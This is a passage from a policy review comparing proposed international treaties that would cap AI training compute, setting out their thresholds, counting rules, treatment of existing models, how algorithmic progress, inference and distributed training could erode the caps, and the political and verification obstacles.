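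| PauseAI, October 2024 | 1 billion parameters (example) | 10^25, 10^12 parameters or better than GPT-4 | no | — | approval before release; perhaps limits on publishing methods | — | all UN members | until training is safe and under democratic control |
| Scholefield and colleagues, March 2025 | institutes decide | only if audits find too much risk | no | — | — | AI safety institutes | the United States and China | — |
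| Aguirre, March 2025 | 10^25 or 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^27 or 10^20 FLOP/s | no | — | speed cap; running counts towards the training cap | international agency | the United States, China and other chipmaking countries | until developers can nearly prove safety |
| MIRI, November 2025 | 10^22 | 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training | no | use allowed | bans on research; no fixed cap on running | Director-General for 30 days, then the United States and China | the United States and China first | no end date |

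The column for existing models has the most gaps, because only the drafts from Miotti and Wasil, ControlAI, and MIRI cover them. A government negotiating from one of the other drafts would still have to decide whether companies could keep selling models they would no longer be allowed to train.

The drafts also differ in how easily their limits can be changed. Article III of the treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets a majority of members present and voting accept changes if the 15-member council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours. That takes eight votes if everyone votes, and six if only eleven do. MIRI's November draft gives each great power a veto instead. A majority could tighten a limit within days of an alarming discovery, but it could also loosen one.

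### Miotti and Wasil's two thresholds

Comparisons of these drafts often list thresholds that trigger different rules. Scholefield and colleagues give Miotti and Wasil's threshold as 10^21 FLOP, TAISC's as 10^23, Trager and colleagues' as 10^24 and PauseAI's as 10^25. Miotti and Wasil's 10^21 is the level from which Article II of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* requires developers to show that they follow safeguards. The article bans training only above 10^24.

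Each of the other figures in the list triggers a different rule. At 10^23 FLOP, TAISC reserves training for its laboratory. At 10^24, Trager and colleagues would require a licence, and at 10^25 PauseAI would bar training by anyone who cannot guarantee safety. If the list is meant to show where supervision begins, 10^21 is right for Miotti and Wasil, but PauseAI's figure should be one billion parameters, which corresponds to roughly 10^20 FLOP.

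The order changes if the drafts are compared only by the level at which an ordinary company must stop. TAISC is the strictest, at 10^23. Miotti and Wasil come next at 10^24, then PauseAI at 10^25, and Trager and colleagues have no ban. Miotti and Wasil's ban is only ten times lower than PauseAI's, although the review's list makes it look 10,000 times stricter.

### Three models under each draft

The next table shows what would happen under each draft if an ordinary company wanted to retrain DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4 or Grok 4 from scratch. These models took about 3 × 10^24, 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, respectively. "Supervised" means the company would have to report the run, obtain a licence or seek approval. The results are based on the drafts' figures for compute, model size and test scores, and assume the FLOP estimates are correct.

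| Draft | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4 | Grok 4 | Copies that already exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | supervised | supervised | supervised | no rule |
| TAISC | laboratory only | laboratory only | banned | no known rule |
| MAGIC | laboratory only | laboratory only | laboratory only | no rule |
| Miotti and Wasil | banned | banned | banned | illegal to own or use |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | depends on assessed risk | depends on assessed risk | depends on assessed risk | no rule |
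| ControlAI | free | supervised | supervised | usable unless a regulator objects |
| PauseAI | supervised (2024), banned (2025) | banned | banned | no rule |
| Scholefield and colleagues | depends on the institutes | depends on the institutes | depends on the institutes | no rule |
| Aguirre | free | supervised | supervised | no rule, but all three are below the cap |
| MIRI | banned | banned | banned | usable, with post-training up to 10^23 FLOP |

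GPT-4's estimated training compute is so close to the ceiling for TAISC's laboratory that if the estimate were 20 per cent too low, the model would move from "laboratory only" to "banned".

PauseAI's October 2024 proposal would have required only the agency's approval for DeepSeek-V3, unless officials expected it to outperform GPT-4. The exam condition in the 2025 version would ban the model.

Training that counts as "free" under ControlAI's proposal can still face restrictions. DeepSeek-V3 falls below the threshold for a training licence, but the largest site that needs no compute licence, with about 100 H100s, would take more than two years to train it at half speed, so in practice a developer would use a licensed site. ControlAI's four prohibitions also apply at any scale. Under Aguirre's tiers, a capable general model might need registration regardless of its compute.

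The strictness of Scholefield and colleagues' proposal depends on a compute threshold that nobody has chosen. If the institutes adopted the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, they would audit GPT-4 and Grok 4 but not DeepSeek-V3. At 10^24 FLOP, they would audit all three.

All three models exceed 10^24 FLOP, so comparing them does not distinguish between drafts with thresholds at or below that figure. A run the size of GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, shows how those drafts would affect smaller developers. TAISC would reserve the run for the laboratory, MIRI and PauseAI would require approval, and Miotti and Wasil would require safeguards. Trager and colleagues, ControlAI and Aguirre would let a company go ahead unsupervised. TAISC is therefore harsher than MIRI on a company that wants to train a model like GPT-3, although TAISC would let somebody train one like GPT-4.

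MIRI's draft would let xAI keep running Grok 4 indefinitely because the model already exists, but would prohibit a competitor from training an equivalent one. Miotti and Wasil's proposal would treat both companies alike, so xAI would lose Grok 4.

### Why equal numbers are not equal limits

Trager and colleagues, the MAGIC proposal, Miotti and Wasil, and MIRI all set a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. If a company planned a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, Trager and colleagues would require it to apply for a licence, while the MAGIC proposal would require it to leave the work to MAGIC's laboratory. MIRI would forbid the run. Miotti and Wasil would forbid it too, and would also forbid the company to own or use an older model trained with that much compute.

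The drafts do not all count a FLOP in the same way either. Miotti and Wasil count 32-bit operations, while Scher and colleagues count 16-bit equivalents or total operations, whichever is higher. If a run performs N operations on numbers b bits long, and a regulator converts in proportion to length, MIRI's count is

N × max(1, b/16)

Miotti and Wasil give no rule for converting other formats. If a regulator applied the same proportional conversion to their treaty, the count would be

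N × b/32

The table gives the number of operations a developer could perform under each draft before reaching 10^24.

| Number format | MIRI | Miotti and Wasil, converted |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5 × 10^23 | 10^24 |
| 16-bit | 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit | 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 |

On this reading, Miotti and Wasil's limit is two to four times looser than MIRI's, although both texts give the same figure. The difference could change the result for one of the three models, DeepSeek-V3. If DeepSeek had done all the training in 8-bit arithmetic, the model's 3.4 × 10^24 operations would count as 8.5 × 10^23 under the converted rule. The run would then be legal with safeguards under Miotti and Wasil's treaty, but more than three times the limit in MIRI's draft.

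The drafts also differ on which computation counts toward a model's total. MIRI counts only computation that adjusts the parameters, so using an existing model to write training data does not count. *Keep the Future Human* also counts data preparation. Miotti and Wasil regulate the compute "required to develop" a system, but define compute to include the resources used to validate, deploy and run it, which leaves unclear what counts. PauseAI counts FLOP "used for training" without defining that phrase.

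A developer might use 4 × 10^23 FLOP to have an older model write training data, 7 × 10^23 on pre-training and 2 × 10^23 on post-training.

- **MIRI.** The pre-training would need approval. The post-training would be illegal, because it is twice the limit of 10^23.
- **Miotti and Wasil.** If only the training counts, the total is 9 × 10^23 and the project is legal with safeguards. If writing the data counts too, the total is 1.3 × 10^24 and the project is banned.
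- **Aguirre.** All three stages count, so the total is at least 1.3 × 10^24, and more if the older model's own training has to be included. If it does not, the project is far below his reporting threshold.

Aguirre's counting method is the most inclusive of the three, but his cap is so high that the method makes no difference to this comparison. Negotiators would have to settle how to count compute before any of these figures could work as law. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* lists the remaining ambiguities in counting FLOP among the limitations of its approach and calls for more precise definitions.

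### Ranking the drafts on each point

The next table ranks the drafts on each point, strictest first. Semicolons separate the ranks, and drafts joined by "and" are tied. Each row leaves out drafts with no known rule or figure on that point.

| Point of comparison | Order, strictest first |
|---|---|
| Where oversight starts | PauseAI; Miotti and Wasil; MIRI; Trager and colleagues; ControlAI and Aguirre |
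| Where companies must stop training | TAISC; MAGIC, Miotti and Wasil, and MIRI; PauseAI; *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre; Trager and colleagues (no ban) |
| Where everyone must stop, laboratories included | Miotti and Wasil, and MIRI; PauseAI; TAISC; Aguirre; MAGIC (no fixed limit) |
| Existing models | Miotti and Wasil; MIRI; ControlAI |
| Running models | Miotti and Wasil; *A Narrow Path*; Aguirre |
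| Research | MIRI; ControlAI; PauseAI |
| States needed | PauseAI; Aguirre; MIRI, and Scholefield and colleagues; MAGIC, and Trager and colleagues; Miotti and Wasil |
| Length of the halt | MIRI; the other drafts that wait for safety, and *A Narrow Path*; Scholefield and colleagues (only after a failed audit); Trager and colleagues (no halt) |

Some of these rankings are debatable. A fixed 20-year term could be longer or shorter than a halt that ends when experts are satisfied, so the table ranks the two equally. On existing models, MIRI ranks above ControlAI because it limits changes to every old model, whereas ControlAI leaves each one to a regulator who may do nothing. On running models, MIRI has no fixed cap, but its technical body could limit how fast chips operate or communicate if it needed to tell inference from training.

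One draft is clearly stricter than another only if it is at least as strict on every point. This is true of a few pairs, such as MIRI's draft compared with Trager and colleagues' proposal. MIRI's draft and Miotti and Wasil's are each stricter on some points. Miotti and Wasil's starts oversight at a tenth of MIRI's level and outlaws existing models, while MIRI's restricts research, caps post-training and requires the two countries that matter most to take part. The TAISC and PauseAI drafts are also each stricter on some points. TAISC's stops companies earlier, but PauseAI's lets nobody train at GPT-4's scale without a guarantee of safety.

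Readers could still rank the drafts by giving each point a weight, but the weights depend on what they fear. MIRI notes that people worried about job losses might want limits low enough to prevent anyone from ever training a model more capable than existing ones, since even small improvements could put many people out of work. MIRI's own aim is to prevent superintelligence. Miotti and Wasil's treaty is stricter than MIRI's draft at protecting jobs, because MIRI would let companies go on replacing workers with Grok 4, but MIRI's draft is arguably stricter at preventing superintelligence, since Miotti and Wasil would not restrict research on better algorithms.

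The cost of a forbidden run is another measure of strictness, because it indicates whom the ban would affect. MIRI estimates that training at its limit of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars, which many companies and some universities can raise. At the same price per operation, a run at Aguirre's cap would cost about a billion dollars. Only a few companies and governments can spend that much, so the cap would inconvenience almost nobody outside the leading laboratories.

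How strict each draft is in practice depends on which states join. If only two small states joined Miotti and Wasil's treaty, its low threshold would stop no frontier training. Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher, but it would stop any run more than twice the size of Grok 4's if the United States and China accepted it.

### What each draft assumes about the danger

The drafts are easier to compare by what they assume about the danger. Miotti and Wasil, PauseAI, Aguirre and MIRI would stop everyone at some level of compute because they hold that nobody can yet build the most capable systems safely. This works only if the limit is below the dangerous level, and MIRI acknowledges that its draft gambles on this. The world would be betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins. Nobody would monitor runs smaller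 than 10^22 FLOP, so the world would also be betting that later, illegal research does not make that amount enough.

MAGIC, TAISC and the Framework Convention would stop everyone except one joint laboratory. Exempting the laboratory makes sense only if much of the danger comes from haste and competition. In case that assumption is wrong, TAISC and the Framework Convention also set a level that even the laboratory may not exceed. *A Narrow Path* combines a 20-year ban with a laboratory and licences, so it does not fit fully into either group.

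Scholefield and colleagues would stop a developer only when audits find too much risk, so their treaty relies on auditors recognising a dangerous system before it does harm. Trager and colleagues take a similar position. Their regulators could refuse a licence but would not ban any size of training run in advance.

PauseAI's rule and Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty are more similar than they look. Both would let a developer train a very large model known to be safe and would stop one known to be dangerous. They differ over models that the tests cannot classify, which today means nearly all large ones. PauseAI would forbid those until somebody could guarantee their safety, while the treaty's wording on the burden of proof could be read as either allowing or forbidding them.

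## Does a cap on training compute still limit what AI can do?

All the drafts that set a limit in FLOP assume that a developer who stays below it cannot build the most dangerous systems. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) divides this assumption into two conditions: advanced models must require large clusters that inspectors can monitor, and any model trained below the threshold must be harmless. Barnett, who helped write MIRI's draft, describes several trends that could undermine both conditions.

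### Compute as a proxy for risk

Sara Hooker, who ran a research lab at the language model developer Cohere, disputes the link between compute and danger. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called the American and European thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere presented the argument to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*. Cohere has a commercial interest in the rules, but Hooker's evidence comes from public results that anyone can check.

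Much of that evidence concerns small models. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters roughly doubled in two years, to 77 per cent. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon-180B, which took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Training a model the size of Llama-3 8B would take only about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, even on the 14.8 trillion tokens used for DeepSeek-V3. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would therefore probably have allowed Llama-3 8B and banned Falcon-180B.

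Hooker also argues that nobody has justified any threshold, because researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. President Biden's order required reports on biology models trained with more than 10^23 operations. The protein model xTrimoPGLM used six times that many, but in Hooker's view it did not pose a clearly different risk. Under MIRI's draft, the same run would need approval and could use only approved techniques.

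Heim and Koessler accept much of Hooker's criticism. They write that compute correlates with a model's prediction errors, errors with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each correlation is loose, so compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk. But they think Hooker overlooks how useful a crude proxy can be. A developer who evades a compute threshold by using less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. By contrast, a company can tune a model to do badly on a test, and nobody can run the test before the model exists.

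The Falcon comparison doesn't refute them, because Meta had better data and methods. Compute is a reasonable way to rank models built with the same methods, but a treaty would have to last through many changes of method.

Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds also supports using them as a filter better than it supports using them as a ban. All else equal, they write, stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds. TAISC, MIRI's draft and Miotti and Wasil's treaty attach the strictest requirement, a ban, to low thresholds. The EU's AI Act lets a provider above the threshold try to show that its model poses no systemic risk, whereas Miotti and Wasil's ban has no such exception. *Beyond Training* (2026) takes a similar position to Heim and Koessler, treating thresholds as a useful first screen but not as a way to govern what happens after training.

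### How fast a cap of 10^24 FLOP loosens

To match a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about GPT-4's estimated compute, a developer at a cap of 10^24 needs methods that are twenty times as efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the time this takes in years is

t = ln 20 / ln g

Researchers disagree about the value of g. The standard study, led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and published in 2024, found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) revised the estimate to sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and also counts gains from post-training, estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

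| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | Time to improve twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | 3 | about 2 to 5 | 2.7 years (about 2 to 5 years) |
| 2025 estimate, most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 | 1.7 years (9 months to never) |
| 2025 estimate, models with the best methods | 9 | 3 to 40 | 1.4 years (10 months to 2.7 years) |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | not a formal interval | 1.1 years at 16, 9 months at 60 |

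Ho and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, and modelled each model's position as

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta used the same methods at several sizes within each family. The estimate of how fast b rose comes from the most capable models. On average, k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

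Most of the uncertainty comes from k. Estimating it from the Llama 2 models alone implies a fourfold yearly gain in efficiency, while the Llama 3.1 models imply a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out. They also assume that efficiency improves at the same rate at every scale, but did not have enough data to test this. If gains are slower for small runs, a low cap would loosen more slowly than the table suggests.

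MIRI's estimate could be too high because developers tune newer models to popular tests, and some test questions leak into training data. Newer models also often use more compute to answer, and the method counts the resulting gains as better training. Still, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who helped produce the sixfold estimate, agreed in an online discussion that threefold was too low an estimate of how fast developers catch up with earlier models.

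DeepSeek-V3 provides a rough check. DeepSeek released it 21 months after GPT-4 and trained it with about a sixth of the compute, yet it scored slightly better on the MMLU exam. That implies training efficiency improved about 2.8-fold a year. The true rate was probably higher, because GPT-4 had already scored 86 per cent and the exam left little room to measure improvement. All the central estimates imply that a company could have trained a model as good as GPT-4 within a 10^24 cap by the end of 2025.

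### What a fixed cap would still do

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would still set developers back a long way. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, Grok 4 scores 2.51 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. A developer with xAI's methods and 1/500 of Grok 4's compute would lose about 1.04 units (0.168 × ln 500). Its model would score about 1.47, making it slightly weaker than GPT-4 was in March 2023.

Progress would also be slower from then on. Leading models have gained about 0.55 units a year, while better methods would add about 0.3 at constant compute. At that rate, a developer at the cap would need three and a half years to reach Grok 4's level. Ho and colleagues estimate that the gain at constant compute is between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year, so the delay could be two to ten years.

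The delay is shorter for a more efficient model. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train gpt-oss-120B, which they describe as near the frontier in 2025. Methods would have to improve only fivefold for a developer to match it within the cap. That would take 18 months if methods improve threefold a year, or seven months if they improve 16-fold a year. Scher and colleagues themselves expect models trained at their proposed limit to be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time an agreement takes effect.

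These estimates assume that methods would keep improving at the same rate under a cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* points out that researchers need compute for experiments, so restricting it may slow them down, though probably not dramatically. But developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists it among the ways to get comparable capabilities with much less compute. If a treaty lets companies keep using Grok 4, they could also use it to train smaller models.

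### Reinforcement learning and other post-training

Reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results such as solving a mathematics problem, is now the main way of teaching models to reason at length before answering. Heim and Koessler's figure of 1 per cent for fine-tuning dates from 2024, when the largest share they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was 14 per cent. They cited estimates that post-training improvements could help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. But they did not expect these improvements to let a model catch up with others pre-trained on orders of magnitude more compute.

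The record since then is less reassuring for a cap. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' scale, and GPT-5 scores 0.56 higher, about a year's progress at the frontier. OpenAI released them just over five months apart, and Epoch AI thinks the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute. Ho and colleagues also found that leading models began improving about twice as fast from April 2024, but that was several months before reasoning models emerged, so they cannot explain the start of the speed-up. (Their test for such changes raised false alarms in 38 per cent of simulations without one.)

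Companies publish little about how much compute they now use for reinforcement learning. Rough estimates imply that DeepSeek used about 18 per cent as much compute to turn DeepSeek-V3 into DeepSeek-R1 as it had used to train V3. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) reports that training a model to benefit from longer reasoning can take very little compute. A separate limit on post-training, such as MIRI's 10^23 FLOP, would therefore stop the largest reinforcement-learning runs but might not stop small, efficient ones.

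### Longer inference

A model can also perform better if its user gives it more compute to work on a question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as one above it, which would defeat the purpose of the threshold. *Beyond Training* gives the hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but only 10^24 if it can reason for longer and make repeated attempts. MIRI's draft would prohibit the larger training run, but the smaller one would be just within its limit.

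Extra inference compute has diminishing returns. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* argues that a GPT-4-level model probably could not make good use of 100,000 times more inference compute, because it takes a lot of research to keep performance from plateauing. Researchers have been making progress on this, however. In results the paper reproduces from ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle test, performance did not plateau as compute rose 10,000-fold.

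Barnett points out that if dangerous amounts of inference need a lot of hardware, they may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. Aguirre's estimate that o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP per puzzle supports this. MIRI would leave at most 16 H100s undeclared, and at half speed these would take between a day and a half and two weeks to solve one puzzle. But monitoring large clusters will give less protection as models need less compute to run. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a report that inference already uses about four times as much compute as training, and predicts that the ratio will rise.

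### Training across many sites

Barnett's first condition fails if a developer can train an advanced model on many small clusters instead of a large one. Google, other companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on this. Barnett cites a 2026 paper on a 72-billion-parameter model that participants pre-trained together over the internet. If they used the common 20 training tokens per parameter, the run took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is more than half of MIRI's cap, but only about 1/800 of Grok 4's training compute.

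Scattered training seems to threaten low caps well before high ones. Running at half speed for a year, 64 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP, while reaching Aguirre's cap of 10^27 would take 64,000. Reinforcement learning requires fewer parameter updates between devices, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, so the move to it may make scattered training easier.

Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or lowering the size at which monitoring begins. Governments could also ask internet providers to look for traffic typical of distributed training. Lowering the monitoring threshold or checking internet traffic would involve far more people than a rule about large data centres, and internet providers would have to examine traffic that mostly has nothing to do with AI.

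### What each response would cost

Most of the drafts rely on lowering the limit as methods improve. The yearly conference in Miotti and Wasil's treaty is slow for this. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the limit becomes six times looser before the next conference, even if delegates fully correct it each time.

As the limit falls, governments have to monitor smaller computers. MIRI's draft sets a threshold of 16 H100s for declaring a cluster. That threshold would have to drop to one H100 after two and a half years if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, after about 19 months if it grows sixfold each year, and after one year if it grows 16-fold. MIRI's team published the 16-fold estimate five weeks after the draft came out. Faster progress makes the draft's restrictions on research more important, and the plan would be harder to sustain if officials failed to enforce them.

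Heim and Koessler do not think a limit must fall as fast as training methods improve. Society might get better at coping with a given capability, for example by using AI to find and fix security flaws, and testing might show that models of a certain size are safer than regulators feared. They also see a case for raising thresholds, since cheaper training brings small companies and universities under rules meant for large developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26, and warns that regulators could be overwhelmed. MIRI would not accept society's ability to adapt as a reason for a looser cap, because it doubts that society could recover from losing control of a superintelligence.

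Hooker would replace fixed limits with one that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, alongside an index of several risk measures. This could work for deciding which models to audit. But if training above the limit were banned, each year's models would be smaller and the limit would keep falling regardless of the danger. A limit set at a tenth of the largest model's compute, an option Heim and Koessler mention for thresholds in general, would fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in two years.

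MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI also propose different ways to slow AI research itself. Barnett expects that governments would need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months. Rules aimed at human researchers would deprive the public of useful AI, and they would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* add limits on how fast AI systems can run, which address inference most directly. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* warns that a threshold including inference would depend on both the model and how people use it. Enforcing such a threshold would also be more intrusive than checking for new training runs. Speed limits do little to stop a system that works slowly for a long time, although Aguirre's cap on total compute partly closes that gap.

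The Framework Convention's tiers, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty's audits and PauseAI's exam condition are based on evaluating the model itself. This avoids the erosion of a compute cap, but the tests it depends on are still immature.

### Which drafts each objection affects

| Objection | Drafts it affects most | Drafts it affects least |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP is a crude measure of danger | TAISC, MAGIC, MIRI, Miotti and Wasil, because the figure alone can trigger a ban | Trager and colleagues, Scholefield and colleagues, because a person reviews the case |
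| Better methods loosen the limit | Aguirre, whose cap starts high and comes with no limits on research | Cass-Beggs and colleagues, Scholefield and colleagues, if their tests work |
| Longer inference adds capability | Trager and colleagues, MAGIC and MIRI, which set no fixed limit on running models | Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* |
| Training spreads over small sites | TAISC, MAGIC, MIRI, Miotti and Wasil, because their caps are low | Aguirre |

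A lower cap on training compute stays effective for longer as training methods improve, but it is easier to reach with scattered chips. A treaty with a low cap therefore needs the chip tracking that MIRI proposes, and one with a high cap needs a quick way to lower it as methods improve.

Nobody knows where the danger begins, so any cap set in FLOP is a guess, and any cap based on risk relies on tests that cannot yet measure it. All the proposed caps would also work less well once somebody had trained a dangerous model. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone. Governments could raise a cap that was too low, but lowering one that was too high would not remove a model that a company had already trained under it.

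## How researchers, companies and governments have responded

Researchers and campaigners have examined the drafts in detail, while companies and governments have mostly looked for ways to slow or supervise AI without capping training compute. But members of both houses of the US Congress asked MIRI for concrete proposals, and a British member of parliament introduced a bill that ControlAI wrote. MIRI warned readers of its first draft that it might have made "some foolish mistakes". It didn't expect such a treaty to pass soon, but thought ratification might not be so hard once the world was more aware of the danger.

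### Researchers' reviews

Barnett's study of how governments could lose the power to restrain AI centers on the MIRI agreement, which he helped write. The agreement also drew support from outside MIRI. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written in November 2026 for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, Larsen and Dean (2026) name it as one of two lasting regimes that governments could set up during a temporary slowdown.

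Much of the other research concerns verification. Koopmanschap and Barten tabulated eight proposals and found thresholds in only four, because the rest deal with checking compliance. This work is useful because inspectors will need ways to count chips whatever the limit is, but it doesn't help determine what the limit should be.

Finke (2026), in the workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, says the drafters have also neglected how a cap would end. Finke examined arms-control and environmental treaties, including the NPT, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none that sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mainly cover a state that wants to leave early.

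Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a cap by four criteria. A good condition should track the real level of risk, even when companies are trying to satisfy it only on paper. It should also leave states enough freedom that they don't break the agreement, be easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks the criteria in that order, and no condition does well on all of them. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers who expect the cap to lapse can spend the last years preparing to race. A council of experts might judge the risk better, but governments could disagree with it about how much risk to accept or whether unemployment counts.

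He recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation writes the conditions for developing AI safely, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. This would put into the treaty what MIRI's drafters left in their notes. It would also postpone the hardest negotiation. If the great powers still disagreed when the period ended, they would need a rule for whether the cap stayed or lapsed, and the side that preferred the outcome under that rule would have little reason to compromise.

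Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, because a member might need to leave quickly if an outsider were building a data centre large enough to compete, and companies have built such sites in about four months. MIRI asks for twelve months because it worries about the member that leaves. Finke's reasoning assumes a high cap, since an outsider aiming for 10^24 FLOP wouldn't need a new data centre. Running at half speed, 1,000 H100s would get there in 23 days.

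### Would states give up an advantage?

In an online discussion of the MIRI draft, one reader asked why a superpower would permanently hand power to another body. The reader noted that after the Second World War the Soviet Union turned down even an American plan to put nuclear weapons under international control. The reader also argued that an American president who feared superintelligence would still have to persuade other politicians and business leaders, who could call the agreement a trick to slow America down if China proposed it first.

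One of the drafters replied that the agreement is meant for a world in which at least some leaders are very worried about superintelligence. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips or risk having their projects disrupted. That answer works well for a country like Brazil, but less well for the United States and China, which would run the embargo. For them the argument depends on fear of the technology, and Abecassis supports it with historical cases of rivals who allied against a common threat.

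Finke offers a closer precedent in IAEA inspections, which were unusually intrusive for their time. He argues that states accepted them because their leaders strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at a third or more. But those leaders had seen Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and no AI accident has been comparable. In the introductory explainer *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) argues that a unilateral slowdown doesn't work. The explainer's scenario for a joint slowdown therefore begins after a "warning shot", meaning an accident serious enough to change minds.

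The US and Chinese governments' behaviour in 2026 gives the sceptics more support than the drafters. The MIRI draft depends on these two governments sharing what they know about each other's chips. When President Trump and President Xi agreed on an AI alert system in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). On 16 November, three days before the two met again, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts feared the chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal would strain relations.

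Public opinion is the best evidence on the other side. An AP-NORC poll in early October found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five people in another poll wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. But neither result shows support for a treaty that lets Chinese inspectors into American data centres, and Finke notes that most countries have little polling of any kind.

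### Cheating and surveillance

A treaty also has to survive parties that sign and then cheat. In a talk about the MIRI treaty, Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledged that inspectors would find it hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists four technologies on which international compute proposals rely and which are not yet good enough for the purpose:

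- meters on the chip that record how much compute it has performed;
- cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules;
- hardware that enforces a limit by itself;
- inspections that keep the owner's data and models private.

MIRI's draft relies on these less than some others because it can fall back on human inspectors and national intelligence services. They would probably notice a secret project the size of Colossus 2, but there is much less evidence that anyone could find a few hundred smuggled chips. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful about supervising the companies themselves. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain how developers build and release frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

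A state could also get around a cap by stealing model parameters. It could then obey the limit in its own training and still run a model that someone else had trained above it. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing parameters from American companies. A working cap would eventually reduce this problem by preventing anyone from training models above the limit, but until then China might obtain each new American model.

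The monitoring that makes cheating harder could also help a government control its citizens. When Scher and colleagues announced their draft in November 2025, they promised to discuss authoritarianism separately. They argue in the draft that uncontrolled development could concentrate power even more, but nobody has evidence for this. The argument also doesn't address the concern that researchers in China would have to explain new projects to the police.

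The risk of intrusive surveillance varies from one part of a treaty to another. Counting chips in large data centres mostly requires monitoring companies, as governments already do in banking and nuclear power. Restrictions on research would require monitoring individuals, and the drafters think thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. A government could reduce the risk by dropping the research rules and keeping the chip rules, but the cap would then have to fall faster, and the surveillance would return once inspectors began checking ordinary computers.

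### The cost of waiting, and when to wait

Even a treaty that works as intended could delay AI's benefits. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, so he has a commercial interest in the forecast. He also has a personal interest, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

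MIRI's drafters reply that people could keep using existing models and that narrow medical systems could be exempt. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would outlaw existing models above its limit, so they could not promise continued use. Even under MIRI's draft, nobody knows how many cures would need a new general model above the cap. The economic loss would grow with the length of the halt. If, to take invented figures, unrestricted AI raised annual growth from 2 to 5 per cent, the economy after ten years would be about a third larger than under a halt.

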